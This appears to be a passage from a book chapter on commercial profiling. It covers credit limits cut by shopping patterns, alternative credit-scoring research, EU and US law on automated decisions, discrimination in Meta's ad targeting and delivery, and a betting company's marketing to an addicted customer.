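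A third option would be to protect only data that reveal an illness with high probability. The CJEU and the ICO both rejected this, and the cancer example suggests why. Only one in 870 flagged women would have the disease, which is below any sensible threshold, but flagged women would still be about 2.9 times as likely to have it as other women their age. An insurer could profit by charging all flagged women more, including the 869 in every 870 who do not have the disease.

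## Credit limits set by where people shop

In autumn 2008, American Express cut Kevin Johnson's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One reason it gave was that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, had a credit score of 764 out of 850 and said he had never paid late, according to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009).

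### The American Express notice

The notice also listed his debt level, repayment history and length of credit history, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Johnson said none of these justified a cut. He had used the card at Amazon, Starbucks and the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday, and he suspected the problem was his first purchase with it at a Walmart near his home. American Express refused to tell him which shops it meant.

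Two days after ABC broadcast Johnson's story in January 2009, American Express announced that it no longer used shopping patterns to set limits, but it did not restore his limit. It told Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *'GMA' Gets Answers*, that shopping patterns had been a "contributing factor" but never the only reason for a cut, and that it had never kept a blacklist of merchants. Two years later, a spokeswoman said that the company's risk models had "hundreds of variables" and declined to explain how it had used shopping patterns, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $7,000 cut was due to where Johnson shopped.

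The Federal Reserve Board's 2010 *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* describes a method that fits this case, although it does not name the card issuer. Before cutting a customer's limit, the issuer looked at the repayment history of other cardholders who had similar credit records and used the same merchants. Some of its merchant codes stood for a single store and others for a whole chain.

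Suppose 3% of cardholders with records like Johnson's default, but the rate is 4.5% among those who also shop at a particular store. The issuer then has a reason to lend less to that store's customers as a group, even though 955 of every 1,000 will repay.

A lower limit can also make someone look riskier to other lenders, because credit scores depend partly on the share of available credit a person is using. For a customer who owes $2,000, a cut like Johnson's raises that share from 19% to 53%, which may lower his score even though he hasn't borrowed any more.

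### CompuCredit's hidden scoring

American Express at least told Johnson why it had cut his limit. CompuCredit, a company based in Atlanta, marketed cards to people with poor credit records and did not tell them that certain purchases could reduce their limits, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) sets out how this worked on one type of Visa card with more than four million accounts. CompuCredit advertised a limit of up to $3,250 but withheld half of it until the fourth month. Meanwhile, a "behavioral" scoring model marked customers down for taking cash advances or for paying any of these kinds of business:

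- direct-marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors and personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars, nightclubs and pool halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

CompuCredit had advertised cash advances as a benefit of the card and sent it out with the advice to "use it whenever and wherever you want!" It cut some customers' limits to less than they already owed, then charged them a fee for being over the limit.

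Some items on the list are plausible signs of financial trouble. People who have their tyres retreaded may not be able to afford new ones, and a couple in counselling may be heading for an expensive divorce. The complaint gives no figures on how well these purchases predicted default. The FTC's case didn't depend on such figures, because it accused CompuCredit of deception for promising credit without adequately disclosing that some uses of the card would reduce it. At least one mailing from 2005 mentioned "behavior scoring", but in a dense block of small print.

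CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting to breaking the law. The FTC (2008) estimated that reversed fees would give customers more than $114 million in account credits. The company also agreed to pay a $2.4 million penalty in a parallel case brought by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a banking regulator. The settlement required the company to disclose fees and restrictions on a card's initial credit more clearly. The terms the FTC announced would not stop a company from scoring people by their purchases if it told them it was doing so.

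### Birdseed and chrome

Canadian Tire, a general retailer, had its own credit card and knew what people bought with it. In 2002, an executive compared cardholders' purchases with their repayments. People who bought premium wild birdseed rarely defaulted, while people who bought chrome car accessories defaulted more often. Duhigg, who later wrote about Target's pregnancy score, described this analysis in a radio interview, *How credit card companies track you* (Vigeland, 2009).

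According to Duhigg, people who spend money on birds they don't own feel a moral obligation that also makes them pay their debts. But buyers of birdseed may simply be older, or more likely to own a house with a garden. The interview doesn't give default rates or the number of customers, or mention Canadian Tire changing anyone's limit because of the analysis. A blog post from the time, *Making predictions using credit card data*, reports finding only one other source online and calls it equally vague. The story is good evidence that a retailer looked for such correlations, but not of how strong they were.

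### How many lenders did this

Congress asked the Federal Reserve Board to find out how common these practices were. The Board surveyed 175 issuers, which supplied nearly all general-purpose bank cards in the United States. Six had cut limits in the previous three years based on where a customer shopped, the type of transaction or similar details, and two were still doing so in November 2009. None reported using information about the products people bought, which ordinary card records don't show.

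The two remaining issuers reviewed about 35 million cardholders in this way in November 2009. They cut about 340,000 limits that month for all reasons, fewer than 1,900 of them even partly because of such data. Over 25 months, about 320,000 cardholders were affected.

These figures are probably too low. The Board told issuers to count the reasons in the notices they had sent to customers, and a notice gives up to four main reasons. If shopping patterns were the fifth most important factor in a cut, the issuer didn't count them. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, argued that the survey also missed some scoring models that issuers bought from other companies.

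Issuers told the Board that bad publicity had discouraged them from using such data. Some credit models have since begun using merchants' names again, but less visibly. Nubank's model, for example, processes a customer's whole history, including the description of each payment, which can include the shop's name.

### How well behaviour predicts default

Neither American Express nor CompuCredit published a test of its method, but researchers have tested similar data. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. Their model used ten traces that any website can record, rather than what people bought. These included the type of device, the time of day, the email provider and whether the customer mistyped their email address.

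About 0.9% of customers with a credit bureau score defaulted. The rate was 5.1% among those who mistyped their email address and 2.0% among those who ordered at night. Only 0.36% of customers who used an Apple computer and T-Online, a relatively expensive email provider, defaulted, compared with 4.3% of those who used an Android device and Yahoo, though more than 95% of this last group paid.

In *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, Lee, Yang and Anderson (2024) tested whether supermarket purchases could predict missed credit card payments. They worked with a conglomerate in an Asian country that owns both a supermarket chain and a credit card company, and matched shopping and card records for 30,089 cardholders, about half of whom had no credit score. People who bought cigarettes or energy drinks were more likely to miss payments, while people who bought fresh milk, shopped on the same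 day each week or stuck to the same brands were less likely to miss them.

The table gives the AUC for predicting default in Germany and for predicting whether a cardholder ever missed a payment in the Asian study.

| Customers | Conventional data | Web traces or groceries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, with a credit score | 0.683 | 0.696 | 0.736 |
| Asia, with a credit score | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.679 |
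| Asia, without a credit score | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.647 |

In Germany, the conventional data were the credit bureau's score. In the Asian study, they included income and occupation, plus the credit score if available.

The web traces did slightly better than the German bureau's score, though their AUC fell to 0.683 on held-out customers. The combined model did best because the two kinds of data were almost unrelated. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is set to catch 60% of defaulters, the bureau's score alone would also flag about 34% of the customers who pay, compared with about 26% for the combined model. Among 100,000 customers, the combined model would wrongly flag about 7,500 fewer people, but only about 2% of those it flagged would default.

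Two features of the German data make this result hard to apply to ordinary loans. The shop had already turned away the customers it considered riskiest, so the test measures only how well the model ranks the rest. Also, 10% to 15% of the defaults were fraud, and odd email addresses may predict fraud better than they predict whether an honest customer can afford a purchase.

Grocery data improved predictions most when the lender knew little else about a customer. Once the lender had a detailed record of the customer's spending and repayments, adding grocery data raised the AUC by less than one percentage point. Grocery data also did little to help distinguish people who pay late from people who never pay. For cardholders with credit scores, it raised the AUC for that task from 0.637 to 0.641, much less than the variation between test groups.

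More recently, according to the academic publisher KeAi (2025), Huse, Haugland and Hunneman found that adding debit-card transactions to credit card data substantially improved predictions of missed payments. The debit data showed when people were paid and how they then spent the money. These details of a customer's own finances are much more closely connected to repaying a debt than buying milk is.

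### Who gains and who loses credit

The main argument for using retail data in lending is that it could help people who have never borrowed, who can't get a loan without a credit history and can't build a history without a loan. Lee, Yang and Anderson (2026), in *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?*, combined a Peruvian company's loyalty-card records with scores based on utility payments and the country's credit registry. In their simulations, adding the retail data raised the approval rate for people without a credit history from 16% to between 31% and 48%. The rate for people with a credit history stayed at about 88%.

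Some applicants can lose access to credit even if the overall approval rate stays the same. A lender that approves 880 of 1,000 applicants under both systems may now refuse 50 people it used to accept and accept 50 others. The same data can also reduce access overall. In their earlier supermarket study, the researchers simulated a lender that used grocery purchases only as a second test for people it had already approved, so nobody gained a card. Its profit per applicant rose by 1.46% among people without credit scores because it rejected more of them, and it was more likely to reject defaulters than others. A lender can therefore use an accurate model to include people or to exclude them, and will probably choose whichever is more profitable.

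These studies also lack repayment records for people whom lenders refused. The ideal experiment would give credit to applicants almost at random, but Lee and colleagues concluded that this would be too expensive or illegal.

### Proxies for poverty and race

Phone type helps predict default partly because it reflects income. Bertrand and Kamenica found that owning an iPhone was one of the best signs of being rich, and Berg and colleagues cite this to explain why iPhone users default less than Android users. A lender that already knows someone's income may penalise them twice for being poor if it also considers their phone type. For a lender that doesn't know, phone type is a crude substitute for income that will be wrong about a rich person with a cheap phone.

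Groceries raise a similar problem. Lee told Blumberg, a writer for Rice University's business school, that people who often buy healthy food are probably more creditworthy. Fresh food can be expensive or hard to find in poor neighbourhoods, so the model may partly be measuring where people live. But she also said that people who buy sale items tend to be better borrowers, so counting those purchases in their favour could help careful shoppers with little money.

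Where people shop can also indicate their race, because many neighbourhoods are segregated and people shop near home. The model that Berke and colleagues trained on Amazon purchases was fairly good at telling Black customers from others. A credit model trained on similar data could learn the same differences if they were correlated with default.

The Federal Reserve Board could not test whether this had happened. To stop lenders from using race, American rules prevent them from collecting the race of their credit card customers, so the issuers had no record of race to compare with their decisions. This also makes it harder to detect whether lenders are using a proxy for race. The surname-and-address method described earlier estimates race without such records, but it introduces errors.

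### Treating someone as an individual

Johnson complained that American Express had judged him by other people's behaviour. Many philosophers think people have a right to be treated as individuals, but they disagree about what this right requires. In 2011, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen considered the view that it requires using all reasonably available, relevant information about a person. On this view, using statistics about groups is acceptable, but ignoring someone's own record in favour of a stereotype is not. American Express might pass this test, since it said that shopping was one of hundreds of variables it used and that debt mattered most.

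Benjamin Eidelson has proposed a more demanding account of what it means to treat people as individuals. It requires giving reasonable weight to the evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, and not treating them as if they could not make their own choices. Johnson had for years chosen to pay his bills on time. Shopping at Walmart was also his choice, but it showed very little about how he handled debt.

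The standard reply, which Frederick Schauer developed in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that every prediction relies on generalisation. A lender could take Johnson's score of 764 as a good sign only because most other people with similar records had repaid. If it was wrong to judge him by other Walmart customers simply because that relied on other people's behaviour, it was also wrong to use his credit score.

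This reply shows that a lender can't avoid generalising, but not that all generalisations are equally fair. A borrower can improve a repayment record by repaying, but Johnson could not make other Walmart customers pay their debts. He could only have avoided the store, if he had known which store had counted against him. Rules like CompuCredit's also discourage people from sensible things, such as seeing a marriage counsellor or repairing a tyre. Berg and colleagues worry that people might censor their ordinary online behaviour if lenders scored it.

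The right to be treated as an individual can also support using more data. A lender that refuses 84% of Peruvians without a credit history is also judging them as members of a group. An applicant's record of paying her electricity bill every month is evidence of her own conduct, and ignoring it is hardly more respectful than considering it. The case for using her grocery purchases is weaker because they are only indirectly related to paying a debt.

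### Reasons and discrimination in US law

Johnson learned about the shops because of Regulation B, the American rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It requires a lender that refuses credit or makes an individual's terms worse to give the main reasons or tell the person how to get them. The Federal Reserve Board says these notices give up to four reasons. American Express gave Johnson its reasons, and the practice ended two days after a television programme quoted them.

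Lenders therefore have a reason to be vague. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator now responsible for these rules, advised that a lender that cuts a limit because of spending behaviour probably has to give more detail than "purchasing history". In Britain, American Express cut a customer's limit from £5,300 to £800 in November 2024. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5970406*, the company explained that it had considered any combination of his "payments and spending history", his debts and his credit report. A customer could not have told from this explanation whether the company had used other shoppers' records.

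Even a specific notice doesn't entitle a customer to a different decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, marital status and several other characteristics, but not by where people shop. Someone in Johnson's position would have to show that the lender used the shop as a pretext for discriminating by one of these characteristics, or rely on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either has no adequate business reason for it or could have met its needs in a less harmful way. Regulators long accepted that the act covers disparate impact, but in November 2025 the Bureau moved to remove it from the regulation. Without it, a model that uses shops as an unintended proxy for race would be much harder to challenge.

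### Automated decisions in EU law

The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

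Credit bureaus argued that the EU's rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them because they only calculate scores and lenders make the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German lender had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, would not tell her how it had weighted the information behind her score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

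A company that scores its own customers, as American Express did, can't pass responsibility to a bureau in this way. A European customer with the same complaint would instead have to show that no employee really influenced the decision and that the lower limit affected him seriously enough. A $7,000 cut might be serious for someone who relied on the card, but less so for someone who rarely carried a balance.

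In February 2025, the Court explained what such a customer can learn, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. In Johnson's case, that could mean telling him that his limit would have been $8,000 if he had not used the card at a certain store.

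If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This matters for scores based on other shoppers' repayment records. Johnson could understand the decision without seeing any individual's record, but he would need to know how much worse the store's customers had repaid. The Austrian ruling of June 2026 held that general statistics behind a score are not personal data, so he probably couldn't demand that figure as data about himself and would have to argue that the explanation made no sense without it.

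## Advertising to people who resemble existing customers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets a company upload a list of its customers and advertise to other people who resemble them, whom Meta calls a lookalike audience. Whenever one of these people opens the app, a second prediction determines whether they see the ad.

### From a customer list to a lookalike audience

Suppose a shop that sells running shoes wants new customers. It uploads its customers' email addresses and phone numbers to Meta, which looks for accounts with the same details. The list must include at least 100 people, according to Meta's *Lookalike Audiences* documentation, updated in June 2026. The shop can also start from people who visited its website or responded to an earlier ad.

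Meta uses the people on the list as labelled training data. It looks for what distinguishes them from other users, such as the pages they follow, and ranks everyone else in the country by similarity to them, using a formula it does not publish. The shop chooses how much of the ranking to use, from the top 1% to the top 20% of the country, and Meta refreshes the audience every three days while the shop is using it.

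The size of the audience therefore doesn't depend on how many people resemble the shop's customers. If 200 million people in a country use Facebook, the top 1% of the ranking is 2 million people. If only 20,000 users would ever buy the shoes, at most 1% of the audience would buy them, even if it included all 20,000. That would still be 100 times the rate among all users, a lift of 100.

The shop doesn't find out who is in the audience or what its members have in common. A data broker's segment at least has a name, such as "Tough Times", that a person can dispute.

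Advertisers now rely less on these lists. Meta's *Audiences Overview* (2026) describes a "broad" approach, in which the advertiser sets only basic limits, such as a location, and Meta's delivery system finds the people. Even when an advertiser chooses a lookalike audience, many campaigns relax its limits by default. Meta's *Advantage lookalike* (2026) explains how to turn this setting off. In his guide *Lookalike Audiences*, marketing trainer Jon Loomer calls the chosen audience a suggestion that is probably doing "very little, if anything".

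### How Meta chooses who sees an ad

Each time Meta has space for an ad, it holds an auction among the ads that could go to that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta choose the bids.

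This auction can turn a modest difference between two groups into an ad that only one of them sees. Suppose a logging company bids $10 per click, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click on its job ad. Ignoring quality scores, the ad is worth 20 cents when shown to a man and 10 cents when shown to a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 15 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women, although a third of the people who would have clicked are women.

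Meta has since added more data and larger models. In 2024, it introduced Andromeda, a system that narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates for each user before later stages rank them. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would also use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose posts and ads. Someone who chats with the assistant about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads, and it left the EU, Britain and South Korea out of the initial launch. However, interests that are not excluded, such as hiking or cooking, can also be correlated with age, religion or health.

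### Who saw the job ads

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether ad delivery could skew an ad's audience when the advertiser had not asked for that. They advertised 11 kinds of job on Facebook, with five versions of each ad showing different people or nobody. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers.

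Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reaches, but not their race. The team therefore built its audience from North Carolina voter records, which list race, choosing white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. It could then use Facebook's report on where people saw the ad to estimate how many of them were Black and how many were white.

In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier job ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. For ads offering houses and flats for sale or rent at different prices, the share of Black users ranged from about 51% to more than 72%.

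The skew could have arisen because men clicked on some ads more often and the system learned from their clicks. To test this, the team made pictures of stereotypically male or female interests 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. When the team targeted the whole United States, the invisible "male" pictures reached an audience that was 58% men, compared with 44% for the "female" ones. People couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically.

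The size of the budget also affected who saw an ad. The audience for one ad was more than 55% men when the team spent very little and less than 45% men when it spent more, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women. An employer with little money could therefore reach fewer women even without any prediction about who wants the job.

Predicted interest is a good reason to choose which music ads most people see, but a weaker one for job ads. Even if men are more interested in lumber work, a woman who would have applied may never learn of the vacancy, and she can't correct a prediction she doesn't know about. Ali and colleagues caution against using their ads to estimate how skewed job ads are in general. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users.

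### A lookalike tool that ignored sex and age

Lookalike audiences can reproduce a skew in the advertiser's list, so a list of a firm's staff who are mostly young men can produce an audience that is mostly young men. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. In the 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to replace lookalikes for housing, job and credit ads with "special ad audiences". The new tool worked the same way but did not use people's age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school, postcode, or the "interested in" field on their profile.

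Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men, made both kinds of audience from each list, and targeted both with the same ad for Google's search engine.

| List uploaded | Result measured | Lookalike audience | Special ad audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women among people reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
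| Men only | Men among people reached | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of other Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black voters | Share of other white voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |

The results for race come from separate lists of North Carolina voters and Facebook's estimates of how much the audiences overlapped. Sapiezynski and colleagues call them only suggestive, because they didn't know the race of most people in the audiences. The results for sex are much firmer. In another test, they made a special ad audience from Facebook's own employees and showed it a job ad. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers.

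The team did not accuse Facebook of breaking the agreement. Removing sex from the data has little effect when many other columns are correlated with it. Suppose men are 1.5 times as likely as women to like each of ten pages. If those Likes are independent within each sex and there are equal numbers of men and women, someone who likes all ten pages is about 58 times as likely to be a man as a woman. The system only has to detect that people on the list like those pages, without estimating anyone's sex.

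The menus of targeting options had a similar problem. Facebook removed "African American (US)", but in 2021 advertisers could still choose "African-American Culture", according to *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*.

### The housing settlement

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination, including in advertising. The department objected to Meta's targeting options, special ad audiences and delivery algorithm. The parties settled the same day, without any finding or admission that Meta had broken the law. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and agreed to stop using special ad audiences for housing. It also dropped them for job and credit ads, as Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*.

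The more unusual condition was that Meta had to change how it delivered housing ads. Its new Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For sex or race, the variance is

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | eligible share − delivered share |

A group's eligible share is its share of all ad views by the targeted users in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but women account for 60% of the views of a housing ad, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and for race in 81%.

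The system does this by raising or lowering the bid. In the logging example, raising the bid from $10 to $16 when the user is a woman would make the ad worth 16 cents, enough to win. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it measures the variance with the surname-and-address method that regulators use to look for lending discrimination. The part that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user, not their race or sex, so the correction relies partly on the same correlations that let bias into the system.

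Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside. Running housing ads without the required label could have got them banned, so they ran ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, each with and without the label. They ran 36 pairs, each on separate but similar audiences, with a budget of $20 per ad. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the label, but with the label it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex had less room to improve, because it was below 5% in 15 of 18 cases even without the label.

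These results probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. The team couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so it estimated them from the average results of the labelled ads, a method that itself makes those ads appear closer to the target. But the changes were large. The hair ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the label and 43% to 44% Black with it.

When the team labelled the same ad as a job or credit offer, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to those categories but had not agreed to any targets for them. This part of the test used only one ad, with three audiences.

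With the correction, labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair ad, the gap narrowed even though both groups saw the ad less. Imana and colleagues found that another method, which splits an ad's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

The team also found gaps in the targets. An ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero, because the formula counts views rather than people. The race target also allows Meta to miss the limit for 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected, though the team did not show that this happens.

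The settlement required an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, to check Meta's compliance, but Guidehouse worked from figures Meta supplied. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, one of the two legal theories behind the lawsuit. When the Justice Department agreed the targets, it announced that court oversight of Meta would run until 27 June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated a month before that date, still bars lookalikes for housing, job and financial ads in the United States, Canada and Europe.

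### Ads matched to personality

In 2017, Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues published three experiments testing whether Facebook ads are more persuasive when matched to personality. Facebook doesn't let advertisers select extraverts, so the team used the same myPersonality data as the 2013 study of Likes to find pages popular with extraverts or introverts, then targeted people who had liked those pages.

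In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer showed women one of two kinds of ad. The extraverted kind had lines like "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the introverted kind had lines like "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw an ad that matched their predicted personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, but not significantly more likely to click. In the other experiments, the ads were for phone games, and matched ads got about 30% to 40% more clicks and 20% to 30% more installations.

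The first campaign reached about 3.1 million women, who made 390 purchases. If half of the women saw a matching ad, matching added about five purchases per 100,000 women. A retailer might welcome that increase, but it is far from mind control. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, made this kind of targeting notorious, but there is no good evidence that its personality profiles changed an election.

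In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the experiments had not assigned people to ads at random. The team chose the audience for each ad, but Facebook chose who within that audience saw it. If Facebook showed the dancing ad to the extraverts who bought the most make-up, and the quieter ad to other extraverts, matched ads would seem more persuasive even if the wording made no difference. Ali and colleagues later strengthened this objection by finding that a picture alone can change an ad's audience.

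Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Each ad did better with the matching audience, which supports their reply. If Facebook had simply found better customers for the dancing ad, that ad should have done better among introverts too. But Facebook optimises each campaign separately, so it could have found better customers wherever an ad matched its audience. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that the matched campaigns got better results, but weaker evidence that the wording persuaded people.

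### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

A more general problem affects any ad aimed at people who resemble customers. Those people may be likely to buy anyway. What matters to the advertiser is the ad's uplift:

uplift = probability of buying with the ad − probability of buying without it

Suppose the running-shoe shop can advertise to one of two groups of 10,000 people.

| | Keen runners | Occasional runners |
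|---|---|---|
| Would buy without the ad | 800 | 100 |
| Would buy with the ad | 820 | 200 |
| Extra sales from the ad | 20 | 100 |

A model trained to find buyers would select the keen runners, and the shop would record 820 sales to people who had seen its ad. If the shop advertised to the occasional runners instead, it would record only 200 sales, but the ad would cause five times as many sales as it would among the keen runners.

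eBay found an extreme case of this when it stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name. In an experiment published in 2015, Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that 99.5% of the lost clicks reached eBay through the free search results instead. Most of these people were already on their way there.

Uplift is harder to predict than buying because an advertiser can't observe the same person both with and without the ad, so no customer's record shows whether the ad made a difference. As with the leaflets for people moving house, the advertiser has to withhold the ad from a random group and compare the two groups' purchases. It should count everyone assigned to each group, including people the platform chose not to show the ad to. Otherwise, the platform's choice of who sees the ad biases the comparison, as Eckles and colleagues described.

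Such tests also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of buyers from 1% to 1.1%, an advertiser needs about 163,000 people in each group. Small shops can't run a test that large, so they have to rely on the platform's figures. Meta offers randomised tests, and in 2025 it introduced a setting meant to identify purchases an ad caused rather than purchases that merely followed it. Meta has a commercial interest in the estimate of how many purchases its ads cause, but it is also one of the few companies with enough data to make one.

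### Refusing targeted ads

In 2017, the British human rights campaigner Tanya O'Carroll noticed that Facebook was showing her ads about babies and motherhood. She had recently learned that she was pregnant and had not yet told people in her private life. The ads alone don't prove that Facebook had worked out she was pregnant, because companies aim such ads at many women who aren't, and a woman who has just had a positive test is more likely to notice them.

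O'Carroll sued Meta in 2022 for refusing to stop using her data to target ads. The GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, gives people an absolute right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, so her legal argument didn't depend on how Meta had chosen the ads. Meta argued that its ads were not direct marketing because advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people, not individuals. Austrian Post had made a similar argument about its party ratings. But Meta used data about O'Carroll to place her in those groups, and the ads appeared on her own screen.

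The ICO, which had fined Easylife, supported O'Carroll's interpretation. In March 2025, shortly before the trial, Meta settled by agreeing to stop using her data to target ads at her. It did not accept her claims, and because no court ruled on them, the settlement binds Meta only in her case. Other British users can get something similar by paying to avoid ads, under a subscription Meta announced that September at £2.99 a month on the web or £3.99 in its phone apps.

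The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive ("special category") data, even if the user consents. The ban has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. A separate law restricts the targeting of political ads, and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU in October 2025.

The ban is easy to apply to a menu option such as "interested in pregnancy" but harder to apply to proxies. In 2024, after complaints from campaigners and questions from the European Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the groups they had joined, which could reveal traits such as religion or politics. Lookalike audiences are even harder to assess. If a company uploads a list of people who bought pregnancy vitamins, Meta may find thousands of other pregnant women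 without either company recording that anyone is pregnant. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly enough that the ban might cover this, but it has not ruled on such a case.

Since September 2025, Meta has been blocking audiences that suggest a health condition or financial status, and its examples include "arthritis" and "credit score". If Easylife had uploaded its list of jar-opener customers under the name "arthritis", this rule should have caught it, but a check based on names would probably miss the same list if it were called "spring customers".

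Advertisers can also learn about people from how they respond to ads. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (Li, 2026) simulated an advertiser that aims ads at different groups and sees which users publicly react or comment. After 160 campaigns, the advertiser predicted a sensitive trait with an AUC of about 0.64, roughly as well as the model trained on Amazon purchases predicted diabetes. The users were artificial, so this is not evidence that advertisers do it. Showing the advertiser only total reaction counts removed the information the method needed.

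## A gambling company's profile of an addicted customer

Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online betting company, rated a gambling addict a "high-value" customer and sent him more than 1,300 marketing emails in two years, according to The Guardian. He sued the company anonymously, as RTM. In January 2025, the High Court in London ruled that the marketing was unlawful because he had not validly consented. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026, and RTM has since taken the case to the Supreme Court. The courts have mostly considered consent, but the evidence also shows how a model can favour addicts without anyone intending it.

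### What the company recorded

Sky Betting built its customer profiles mainly from customers' own transactions, according to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company held about 500 pieces of data on each customer at any time and updated them continuously. These included the customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". Other companies supplied more data.

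The marketing team used all this to sort customers into segments and to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes several that came out in evidence. One predicted which people who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games, and a third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" of a particular game so that the company could improve their offers. Emails to RTM offered him bonuses and new products, or reminded him how much he could win.

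Unlike a data broker, a betting company can easily check such predictions, because it soon sees whether the customer placed the bet.

RTM reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years. His claim covers only about two of those years, and no court has decided how much of the loss Sky Betting's marketing caused. He was heavily in debt and suicidal when the company selected him for campaigns, according to The Christian Institute's *Gambling giant unlawfully bombarded suicidal gambler with ads*.

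### Why a list of valuable customers includes addicts

A betting company earns what its customers lose. If it trains a model to find valuable customers, the model will give positive weights to whatever correlated with large losses in the past, such as frequent deposits, long sessions and playing several kinds of game. People who can't stop gambling do all of these things.

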